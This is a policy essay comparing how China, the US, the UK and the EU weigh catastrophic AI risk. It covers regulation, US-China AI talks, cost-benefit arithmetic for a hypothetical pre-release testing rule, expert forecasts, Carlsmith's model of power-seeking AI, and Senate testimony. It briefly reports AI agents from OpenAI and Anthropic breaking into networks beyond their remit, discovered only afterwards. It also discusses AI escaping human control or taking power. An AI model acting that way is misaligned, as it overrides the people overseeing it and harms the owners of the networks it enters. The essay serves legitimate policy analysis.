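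China, unlike the EU and the US federal government, already makes companies wait for a regulator. The CAC could use the same filing procedure for catastrophic risks by adding tests for dangerous capabilities. But the 2023 rules exclude AI that companies develop or use without offering it to the public in China, so they would not have covered OpenAI's July test even if it had taken place in Beijing.

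One binding measure, the ethics review rules in force since December 2023, applies to research. An institution needs approval from its ethics committee and a second review by outside experts to develop algorithms that can mobilise the public, or highly autonomous decision systems for situations with safety or health risks. Reviewers have no published threshold for deciding when the risk of people losing control of a system is grounds to refuse a project.

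More rules followed:

- Since September 2025, services must label AI-generated content visibly where it could mislead people, and also put hidden labels in the file data.
- Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mention AI for the first time. Article 20 commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. It sets no specific duty for developers of powerful models.
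- Since 15 July 2026, rules have governed AI services that imitate human personalities and form emotional bonds with users. The CAC's draft of December 2025 would have made companies remind people to take a break after two hours and have a human take over when a user talked of suicide.

The last set of rules affected companies before it took effect. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable human-like custom agents. Emotional dependence on chatbots already harms people, and officials regulated it within seven months of publishing a draft. They have issued no comparable rule on loss of control since the 2024 warning.

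A general AI law might have filled the gap. The State Council put one on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it off the plan for 2025.

### Is catastrophic risk guiding policy?

Some observers think the Chinese state now counts losing control of AI as a danger, at least in part. Xi himself has called for AI to remain under human control, which matters in a system where officials compete to carry out the leader's instructions. The drafters have strengthened the relevant passages every year. When reporters asked in September 2026 about warnings from US researchers, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said governments should promptly strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control". He added that China was committed to "the bottom line of security", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

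Officials might say all this mainly for foreign audiences. TC260 publishes an English translation of the framework, and the government presents it as part of China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Sheehan and Singer considered this possibility but concluded that the second version was mainly for domestic use. They point out that the CAC released it during a national cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, and that the first version had already led to Chinese standards. Their argument seems sound for the framework as a whole, but it is weaker for the passages on catastrophe because the first of those standards were about labelling.

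The other reading is that officials mention catastrophe, but content control and growth decide what they do. Sheehan and Singer say that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of the binding rules, and that China currently weighs development more heavily than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written when version 2.0 came out, says that the academic debate on AI governance seems to have had little influence on policy and that the CAC had not rushed into new binding law. The rules on human-like services have since made the second point out of date, but they do not concern catastrophe.

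The security services provide more evidence for this reading. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six dangers from AI in the magazine China Cyberspace, as reported in HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. The first was hostile forces using fake videos and automated accounts to threaten the political system. The others were cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign technology monopolies, strain on social governance and changes in warfare. As reported, the list did not include loss of human control, though Chen was following the newest systems closely enough to name Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model under cyberattacks.

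Changes to the generative AI rules in 2023 fit this pattern, with officials giving way to industry on accuracy but not on politics. The CAC's April draft required AI-generated content to be true and accurate. After companies and academics objected, the July version asked only for effective measures to improve accuracy and exempted research that does not provide services to the public. It kept the duty to respect core socialist values.

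On present evidence, the second reading explains the binding rules much better, while the first may describe where the standards are going. The two overlap more than they seem to because, as Sheehan and Singer point out, an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the party's control. Leaders who already treat a loss of control over information as a threat to their rule have reason to dislike an AI that nobody can shut down, even if they don't accept Christiano's coin-flip estimate. The clearest sign that they were acting on this concern would be a standard that required developers to test whether a model could escape human control and to hold back any model that failed. None of the binding rules described here requires this.

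### What outsiders cannot see

The CAC usually publishes draft rules for comment, explains the final ones in a question-and-answer statement, and posts commentaries by experts who helped draft them. Outsiders can compare the draft and final versions to see what changed, as with the 2023 rules. The authorities do not normally say who asked for each change or why they accepted it.

Chinese authorities also do not publish a ranking of the nearly thirty risks that Sheehan and Singer counted in version 2.0, or an estimate of how likely any of them is. Experts can send confidential reports to the leadership, and a warning about AI takeover may have reached Xi that way, but outsiders would not know whether it convinced him. They also cannot tell how often the CAC has asked a company to delay a model, or whether it did so for political reasons or because the model was dangerous.

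Courts have little influence over which AI dangers count in China. A judge can review an individual official decision, along with the lower-level guidance behind it, but cannot strike down a ministry's regulation. A company cannot go to court to make the CAC disclose its scientific reasoning, the way titanium dioxide makers forced the EU to defend its own, and a citizen cannot argue in court that officials ignored a serious danger.

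This makes both readings hard to refute. If Beijing announced a strict rule on powerful models, an observer could attribute it to years of private concern or to a sudden political decision, and the public evidence for each would be nearly the same. British and American documents can mislead too, since officials sometimes write an appraisal after the minister has decided, but they at least contain a stated reason that others can challenge.

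### The dialogue with Washington

China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held the first during trade negotiations in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. They agreed to meet again by the end of November and to set up a channel for communication on AI incidents, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Wallstreetcn's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*. The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, and the two officials who lead it handle economic policy.

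The governments then described the agreement in slightly different words. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both promised to discuss risks and benefits. Trump said Xi seemed to like his term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", which does not commit China to using the term.

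Chinese officials said little about the next round. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when it would take place and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokeswoman, told the reporter to ask the department in charge, as Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* reported. Most of the detail came from Washington. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

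Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the meeting contained the agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account said that both countries should prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

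The next round of the US-China AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that it cover what developers must do before they release a system. Chinese regulators have checked services before release for several years, though mostly for content, and US testers have more experience with dangerous capabilities.

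The incident channel is the most concrete promise, and it depends on each country's domestic rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to require big AI companies to report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would probably trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital.

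Neither the United States nor China has quite the reporting duty that Triolo has in mind. In the United States, reporting depends on state laws such as California's. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, in most cases within four hours. That rule is about attacks on the operator's own network, so a Chinese laboratory whose agent had broken into someone else's network, as OpenAI's did in July, might reasonably conclude that the victim had to report it.

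## How would one AI safety rule fare in each system?

Suppose a rule required developers of the most capable AI models to submit them for independent testing before release, at a cost of $1 billion a year for ten years. The rule aims to lower the yearly chance of an AI disaster. In one version, the disaster would kill 10,000 residents of the jurisdiction considering the rule, more than three times the death toll of the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the other, it would kill 1 million, somewhat fewer than Covid-19 killed in the United States.

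These figures are illustrations, not estimates. The $1 billion covers the testers and their computers but not the sales that companies would lose if testing delayed a product. Those lost sales could exceed the cost of the testing.

### The price of a small risk

Officials in Washington and London would start by putting a monetary value on the deaths. US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is based on the price of a small change in the risk of dying. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,370 a year for a job that adds a one in 10,000 annual chance of death. Together they receive $13.7 million a year, and on average one of them dies from the added risk, so the value of a statistical life is $13.7 million. The US Department of Transportation uses that figure in 2024 prices, a little above the range OMB gave in 2023.

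The British equivalent is the value of a prevented fatality, a little over £2 million, which HM Treasury tells officials to take from the Department for Transport. The Treasury's value for a year of good health gives a similar figure. It is £70,000 in 2020–21 prices, as a minister confirmed in a written answer that the website Parallel Parliament reproduces in *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025). If a victim loses 40 healthy years, and an official discounts them at 1.5%, the loss comes to about £2.1 million.

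British officials do not all put the same value on a year of good health. NICE, which advises the health service on which treatments to fund, valued it at only £20,000 to £30,000 in 2025, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025). At those values, the testing rule would have to save between two and four times as many lives as at £70,000. The £70,000 figure comes from surveys of what people would pay, a method the Treasury calls potentially unreliable.

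### The sums in Washington and London

The rule breaks even if it cuts the yearly probability of the catastrophe by its cost divided by the loss, as in the US calculation for a security rule. For 10,000 deaths the loss is 10,000 × $13.7 million, or $137 billion, so a rule costing $1 billion breaks even if it cuts the probability by 0.73 percentage points. The table's British column uses an assumed exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound.

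| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $1 billion | £750 million |
| Value of one death avoided | $13.7 million | £2.1 million |
| Deaths the rule must prevent in an average year | 73 | 357 |
| Cut in yearly probability needed, 10,000 deaths | 0.73 percentage points | 3.6 percentage points |
| Cut in yearly probability needed, 1 million deaths | 0.0073 percentage points | 0.036 percentage points |

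If the US value were $13 million, the American figures would be 0.77 and 0.0077, so a small change in the value placed on a life hardly matters. The difference between the two countries matters more. A British official would need the same rule to work almost five times as well, only because the UK government puts a lower monetary value on reducing a small risk of death.

These values suit this rule fairly well, though nobody should use them for the certain death of a whole population. At break-even, the rule costs each US resident about $3 and cuts their yearly risk of death by about one in 4.7 million, which is the kind of small trade the values describe. The Treasury says its values are not for emergencies or rescues, but that does not rule them out for a measure that works in advance.

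The percentages are reductions in the yearly chance of a disaster, so the chance without the rule must be at least that large. If testing removed a tenth of the danger, the yearly chance of the smaller disaster would have to be 7.3% to justify testing in the United States, or about one in two over nine years. For the larger disaster, the yearly chance would have to be 0.073%, or one in 1,370. Testing is therefore hard to justify by the smaller disaster alone, and the probability at which the larger one would justify it is too low to check against experience.

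Counting injuries, economic damage and the loss of self-government would lower these thresholds, and counting the cost of delayed products would raise them. If delays cost another $4 billion a year, every figure in the last two rows would be five times as high.

An American official would still need a statute, and OIRA would ask why she believed testing could achieve the cut. A British official could avoid the question by treating the rule as a national security measure and looking only for the cheapest way to get the models tested.

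### When the loss comes later

Discounting does not affect the result if the costs and the avoided losses fall evenly over the same ten years. Write C for the yearly cost, L for the loss and Δp for the cut in probability. An analyst compares

C × A with Δp × L × A

where A is the sum of the ten yearly discount factors. At 3% A is 8.53 and at 7% it is 7.02, but it appears on both sides and cancels. Washington's two rates therefore give the same break-even probability.

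The February 2026 Green Book breaks this symmetry because it discounts lives at 1.5% and costs at 3.5%. This gives lives slightly more weight and lowers the British threshold for the smaller disaster from 3.6 to about 3.2 percentage points. The standard rate has since fallen to 3%. If the Treasury also followed Freeman and Groom in dropping the separate health rate and letting the value of health rise by about 2% a year, the threshold would stay at about 3.2 percentage points.

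The discount rate matters much more if the disaster comes later. Suppose ten years of testing brought no benefit during that time but taught people enough to prevent a disaster in year 30. The table uses the US value of a life and applies each rate to both costs and deaths.

| Discount rate | Share of its value that a loss in year 30 keeps | Cut needed in that year, 10,000 deaths | Cut needed in that year, 1 million deaths |
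|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 13% | 39 percentage points | 0.39 percentage points |
| 3.5% | 36% | 17 percentage points | 0.17 percentage points |
| 3% | 41% | 15 percentage points | 0.15 percentage points |
| 1.5% | 64% | 11 percentage points | 0.11 percentage points |

The rule needs almost four times as large an effect at a 7% discount rate as at 1.5%. Freeman and Groom's "social insurance" rate would lower the required effect further. If officials discounted at 1.5% while the value of health rose by 2% a year, a life saved in year 30 would be worth about 16% more than a life saved today.

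A British official might never reach this question. If she used the Green Book's usual ten-year period, she would count all of the costs but none of the deaths avoided in year 30, so the rule would fail at any discount rate.

### What Brussels and Beijing would want instead

An EU official could include the same break-even figures in an impact assessment, but her proposal would not depend on them. The 2026 break-ins would probably be enough to show that the early steps are more than conjecture. She would then have to explain how break-ins could lead to thousands of deaths, for example through hospitals or power grids, and say which steps nobody has observed.

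She could establish that the harm is serious without choosing between 10,000 deaths and 1 million. The size would matter when she argued that the burden was proportionate. So would the probability, because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, under the AI Act measures for the most powerful models should take account of the "severity and probability" of the risks. But she could describe the probability in words.

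She would find it harder to show that the existing duties are too weak, since developers must already test these models themselves. She has some good evidence: OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered their agents' break-ins only after they had happened. A company would reply that the Commission can already appoint outside experts to evaluate a model that worries it, which is milder than testing every model. If the proposal became law, several years of clean test results would give officials a reason to drop it when they reviewed it.

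China has no published test that a proposed rule must pass, so how an official in Beijing would argue for one has to be inferred from how earlier rules came about. He would begin by citing the leadership, and Xi's July 2026 demand that AI stay under human control would help him. He would then have to persuade the ministries that sign AI rules that testing would not hold back Chinese companies. A cost of one billion dollars would probably worry them less than the chips and months that testing used up.

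The administrative process would be easier for him than for his counterparts, because he could add the tests to the existing filing procedure, perhaps first as a technical standard. The testers would be independent of the company but hardly of the state. He could appeal to "extreme-case thinking" when he raised the risk of a million deaths. His opponents could also use it to warn that China might fall far behind the United States in AI, and the leaders would have to decide which outcome was worse.

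### Asking the experts

An American or British official who wanted a baseline probability would probably look at surveys first. In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Among those asked whether future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median answer was 5%. Another group was asked more narrowly whether people's inability to control AI would cause such an outcome, and their median answer was 10%.

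The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so much of the difference must come from the wording or from which researchers happened to get each question. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. Expertise in building AI systems is also different from expertise in forecasting their effects on society.

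The Forecasting Research Institute tried to address the last problem in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts on various dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting short-term political and economic questions. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised them, and could earn money for accuracy and persuasive reasoning. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and to kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The table spreads each median forecast evenly over 78 years and shows how much of the danger the testing rule would have to remove to break even in the United States. It assumes that Americans die in the same proportion as everyone else.

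| Median forecast | Chance by 2100 | Average chance a year | Share of the danger the rule must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, a tenth of humanity dies | 2.13% | 0.028% | 1 in 130 |
| AI experts, a tenth of humanity dies | 12% | 0.16% | 1 in 760 |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.38% | 0.0049% | 1 in 230 |
| AI experts, extinction | 3% | 0.039% | 1 in 1,800 |

The two groups disagreed by a factor of six or eight, but on either set of figures the rule would need to remove less than 1% of the danger to pay for itself. An official who trusted the arithmetic would not need to decide which group was right. A weak point is the assumption that the danger is spread evenly over time, because forecasters may have placed most of it long after the rule's ten years. In that case the rule would have to remove a larger share of a smaller risk to pay for itself.

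Another official could compare the forecasts with the risk thresholds that Britain's nuclear regulator uses. The experts' median forecast implies that each person's yearly risk of dying in an AI catastrophe is at least one in 6,100, which is above the regulator's limit of one in 10,000. The superforecasters' median implies a risk of about one in 36,000, which is within the limit but far above the one in a million that the regulator broadly accepts. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that AI is lightly regulated even on the superforecasters' lower estimate.

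Neither group's forecasts for 2100 can be checked for a long time, but both groups underestimated AI's short-term progress. The median superforecaster gave a 2.3% chance, and the median expert 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. This does not show that the groups underestimated AI's danger, which also depends on how people respond.

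Debate did little to bring forecasters together. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a later project by the same institute, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent weeks reading and debating each other's reasons. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The two groups made similar predictions on most near-term questions. They disagreed mainly about how quickly people could fix problems and how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs, and a survey cannot settle either question.

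### Building a probability from parts

A structured model divides the claim into steps and estimates each one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asked whether people would be able to build capable AI agents that plan by 2070 (65%), would have strong reasons to do so (80%), and would find it much harder to build safe ones than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use (40%). He then estimated the chance that some of these would seek power in damaging ways (65%), that this would grow until humans lost power permanently (40%), and that such an outcome would be a catastrophe (95%). Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so he could multiply them:

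0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Unlike a single survey number, a step-by-step estimate lets an official see where she disagrees and where a rule would act. Independent testing would mainly affect the fourth and fifth steps, by catching dangerous models before release and warning people early. If it cut the estimate for each of those steps by a tenth, the total would fall by about a fifth.

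But multiplying the probabilities of many steps can lower the total simply because there are more steps, and small errors in each add up. When Carlsmith's funder, Open Philanthropy, asked reviewers for their own figures for the same steps, their totals ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Even a perfect testing rule would not be worth $1 billion a year at the lowest total, but at the highest it would be well worth hundreds of times that amount.

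Koessler and colleagues propose modelling one specific route, such as AI helping a criminal group to carry out a cyberattack, from the AI's abilities to the damage. Historical data can fill in some of the steps, since people know roughly what cyberattacks cost. No such data exist for the later steps of an AI takeover.

### Writing the disaster first

Scenario methods describe an event first and put numbers on it afterwards. Carpenter and colleagues take their model from US terrorism insurance. Every year the Treasury Department asks insurers what they would lose in hypothetical attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning, with the wind from the south-west. Insurers work out which customers are inside the zone and add up the damaged property, lost business and medical bills.

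For AI, Carpenter and colleagues would have one team write detailed catastrophes and a separate group of underwriters, the people at insurers who price risks, estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would then repeat the exercise. The simplest version of their model adds up the losses from all the events in a period:

total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₙ

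where n is the number of events and each Z is the cost of one. The expected yearly loss is then the average number of events a year times their average cost. An analyst who counts only disasters that have occurred would enter zero for AI catastrophes. They call this habit of judging the future by past experience the Lucretius problem.

Keeping the teams apart prevents scenario writers from setting the odds on their own scenarios. Under the proposal, scenarios would also be "thick", describing what caused the disaster and what could have stopped it. That would help in assessing the testing rule, because underwriters could price a scenario with and without independent testers, and the difference would be an estimate of the rule's effect. Surveys have seldom included questions about a particular rule.

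The insurance precedent is limited, however, because insurers in the Atlanta exercise estimate the losses if the bomb goes off, not the chance that it will. Underwriters would have to estimate the AI probabilities by judgment, like everybody else, with no claims history to correct them. Carpenter and colleagues have worked out mathematically how their process should behave, but they have not shown that two groups of underwriters would agree when they tried it on an actual catastrophe.

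### How much spending economists would justify

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, goes beyond break-even figures to work out how much a government should spend. It uses ordinary US cost-benefit analysis and counts only the deaths of people alive now. Shulman and Thornley think a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI, costing less than $400 billion over a decade, would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. At $13.7 million a life, sparing 340 million Americans a one in 1,000 chance of death is worth about $4.7 trillion, more than 11 times the cost.

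They support the 0.1-point figure with a thought experiment. They ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit what people know about this one, and suggest that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This estimate is an intuition about a small number. Many readers will find it modest, but someone whose intuition is one in 100,000 would reject the whole package on the same arithmetic. The reasoning is still useful to an official because it removes the common objection that she must care about people in the distant future, or accept a contested philosophy, to think that governments spend too little.

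The Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs AI's benefits as well. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) he supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly chance of human extinction, and asks how long people should keep using it before they stop and live on what they have gained. In his simplest model, they should continue as long as

growth rate > yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life

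where he measures the last term in years of average consumption. He sets it at six today. Since 10% is more than 6%, people should start. As they grow richer, life becomes more valuable compared with further consumption, and they should stop when its value reaches ten.

How long people run AI before stopping depends on their relative risk aversion, the γ in Weitzman's theorem. With γ = 1, they run it for 40 years, become 55 times as rich, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, they stop after four and a half years, having accepted a risk of about 4%, and with γ = 3, they stop after two and a half years, at about 2%. A government cannot determine by experiment which γ describes its citizens' attitude to extinction, and the values economists consider normal give answers ranging from reckless to cautious. Jones also finds that people should accept much more danger if AI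 extends their lives, because both the benefit and the risk are then measured in lives.

His second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), compares AI with Covid-19. The United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output to deal with a virus that threatened to kill about 0.3% of its people. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending about 5% of output a year if it removed the danger completely. After allowing for less effective spending, Jones concludes that at least 1% of output a year can be justified without counting future generations. For the United States that is around $300 billion, 300 times the cost of the testing rule. As Gan notes, Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research.

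A 1% risk is already large for such a price, and most people could not pay $100,000. Jones's full model accounts for this by letting people run short of money as they spend more. The model does not determine how much risk each dollar removes, so he tries a wide range of values. Spending a lot is worthwhile over much of that range, but near the low end, where each dollar removes the least risk, the best amount is little or nothing.

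### What testing itself would change

All these estimates depend on how much the measure would reduce the risk, which is the number with the least evidence behind it. Gan's model appears to supply that number. In the model, moving computing power to safety research early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, and customers lose about two months of the services they would otherwise have had. Both changes cut the danger accumulated over time by about half. The two reductions are similar because the model assumes that safety knowledge reduces every later danger by the same proportion, whatever its size. The 75% starting figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

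Testing does less than research because it makes a model safer only if somebody acts on the results. If testers recognised three in ten of the models that could cause a disaster, developers held back or repaired half of those, and the repair worked half the time, the rule would remove 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5%, of the danger. On the US figures, it would break even at a yearly chance of 0.097%, about one in 1,030, for the larger disaster, or 9.7% for the smaller one.

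The rule could also make AI less safe. A company with a clean test certificate might release a model more widely or drop some of its own monitoring, and another might move its development abroad. An official who counted only the rule's positive effects would be partly assuming that it works.

Two of the three parts can be measured. Officials could hide known dangerous abilities in models and count how many the testers found. They could also count how often a developer changed a release because of a report. AISI, which already tests companies' models, is well placed to publish both counts. Officials would still have to rely on somebody's judgment about the third part, whether a repair would hold during an actual takeover attempt.

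## What happened when the same experts and reports reached all four governments?

No government has yet put a rule like the $1 billion testing rule through its procedures. But officials in all four governments have heard the warning behind it, often from the same few people, and some of their replies are on record.

Five people appear most often. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at Berkeley. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic. In May 2023 Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei were among the first to sign a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no probability, route to the harm or remedy. Rishi Sunak, then the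 British prime minister, answered that his government was looking at it "very carefully". In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence to the European Parliament. Two prominent Chinese researchers, Zeng Yi and Zhang Yaqin, also signed, but the Chinese government apparently did not reply publicly.

The table lists the best-documented occasions when these people or their companies addressed the four governments or met scientists in China. The last column gives a related official step within a year, whether or not officials credited the experts with it.

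| Who and where | What they said or proposed | What officials took up | Related step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, US Senate, May 2023 | The technology can go "quite wrong"; license the most capable models | Jobs, elections, lawsuits, a new agency | Senate bill for an agency, not passed |
| Altman and Amodei, Downing Street, May 2023 | Dangers up to existential threats | Voluntary safety measures | AI safety summit, November 2023 |
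| OpenAI, Brussels, 2022–23 | General-purpose models should not count as high-risk in themselves | Whether OpenAI would obey the AI Act | Deal on the Act, with heavier duties only for the most powerful models |
| Amodei, Bengio and Russell, US Senate, July 2023 | Biological weapons within two to three years; loss of control; tests and licences | Elections, company ownership, Taiwan's chips, a new agency | Senators' outline of a licensing law, not passed |
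| Bengio and Russell, Beijing, March 2024 | Five things no AI system should do | No published reply | First Chinese framework lists similar dangers |
| Bengio, EU Code of Practice, 2024–25 | Duties for companies, including on loss of control | What companies would have to do | Code completed, July 2025 |
| Hinton, Shanghai, July 2025 | AI may become too clever to switch off | No published reply to him | Second Chinese framework stresses human control |
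| Hinton, closed briefing for US Congress, September 2026 | About a year left to act | Powers to shut AI systems down | Bills under discussion |
| Altman, Amodei and Bengio, UN Security Council, September 2026 | A risk to all humanity; common testing standards | International rules, which the US opposed | US–China channel for AI incidents |

### What senators asked in 2023

The fullest records come from two hearings of a US Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. At the first, on 16 May 2023, Altman suggested that the government might license and test models above a certain level of capability. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, then read out Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal added that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, which were Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare, and Altman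 answered about jobs. According to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, another witness, the retired New York University professor Gary Marcus, then said that unemployment was probably not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told them what was. Altman replied that he feared the industry would cause "significant harm to the world" and that this could happen in many ways, but he described none of them.

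Josh Hawley asked whether models that predict survey answers could help campaigns manipulate voters. Dick Durbin regretted that Congress had shielded social media companies from lawsuits. He came closest to the legal question that a US regulator has to answer first when he asked which existing agency could respond to the dangers the witnesses described. Marcus thought the country probably needed a new cabinet-level body. Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker supported the idea of a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Michael Bennet introduced a bill to create one shortly afterwards, according to the technology news site TechTarget.

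Amodei, Bengio and Russell made more specific claims on 25 July. Amodei said that AI tools could already fill in some of the steps in making a biological weapon that textbooks leave out, though unreliably, and that in two to three years they might fill in all of them. He wanted compulsory tests before release, but admitted that the science of testing was at an early stage. Bengio thought human-level AI might arrive within a few years or a few decades, and asked for licences and much more safety research. Russell wanted regulators to make companies withdraw any system that broke certain rules, and wanted a "kill switch" for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves.

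The witnesses volunteered some of the numbers that cost-benefit analysts look for. Russell put the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more, but the hearing produced no dollar figure for a catastrophe. He also said the safety standard for nuclear reactors had risen from one major core accident in 10,000 years to one in ten million as engineers came to understand their designs, while people's understanding of AI was still in its infancy. According to the transcript in the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Bengio said that by his calculations the right regulation could lower the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100".

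Bengio estimated how much the remedy would reduce the danger, which Christiano's claim does not include. If rules costing $1 billion a year removed 99% of the danger, they would break even once the yearly chance of a disaster that killed a million Americans reached about one in 13,600. Nobody asked Bengio how he had worked out his estimate. Blumenthal turned to Russell, and when Hawley's turn came, he asked where most AI chips are made.

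No senator asked any of the three witnesses how likely a catastrophe was until the final exchange, which was about open-source models. Blumenthal asked whether compulsory incident reports would hold back innovation, and Amodei thought they would not. That was the closest anyone came to asking about the drawbacks of a remedy. Amy Klobuchar asked about faked political videos and telephone scams, and Marsha Blackburn asked about musicians whose songs companies use to train AI. Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic and about Kenyan workers who earned less than $4 an hour screening violent text for ChatGPT. When Amodei advised protecting the supply of chips, Hawley moved the discussion to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

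The senators accepted that the hazard was real without examining it, and they spent most of their time on harms that their voters already knew about. Blumenthal said that the dangers were no longer science fiction and wanted an agency with real powers, though he doubted that a pause in AI development would happen.

Officials seldom tie a law to a particular witness. Senator Blumenthal did so once, saying that he and Senator Hawley had based a bill on testimony from earlier panels. The bill addressed a familiar harm by letting people sue AI companies over harmful content such as faked videos. In September 2023 the two senators also published an outline of a law that would require licences for advanced models and create an independent oversight body. Congress passed neither. Amodei had told them to aim for 2025 or 2026 if they wanted tests in place in time.

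### London and Brussels

Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, met Sunak in Downing Street eight days after Altman's first Senate hearing. They discussed voluntary safety measures and international cooperation, and their joint statement with the prime minister listed dangers ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Two weeks later, Sunak announced that Britain would host an AI safety summit.

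On the day of the Downing Street meeting, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, replied that there was no point in attempting blackmail, and Altman soon said that OpenAI had no plans to leave. OpenAI had already argued to the Commission in 2022 that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not inherently a high-risk system. That position is compatible with requiring licences for much more capable models, but officials in Brussels were dealing with a company that wanted less regulation, while Altman had asked the US senators for regulation.

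British parliamentary committees heard the warning from other people too. In January 2023 Michael Cohen, a researcher at Oxford, told a House of Commons committee that superhuman AI could kill everyone. That August the committee put an "existential challenge" last on its list of twelve issues for ministers to address. In February 2024 a House of Lords committee gave an opinion on likelihood, which few official bodies have done. It concluded that existential risks would almost certainly not appear within three years and very probably not within ten. It called wider concerns about these risks exaggerated and did not want them to distract ministers from more immediate dangers. The peers relied on judgment, as Christiano does, but came to a very different answer.

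Bengio had a much more direct role in the EU. In September 2024 the Commission appointed him to chair the group on technical measures against systemic risk, one of four expert groups drafting the Code of Practice. Marta Ziosi and Markus Anderljung, who have both written about how poorly anyone can estimate AI risk, became vice-chairs of other groups. Legislators had already named problems of control in the Act's recitals, so the drafters could debate what companies should do about a loss of control without first proving that it was likely enough to regulate.

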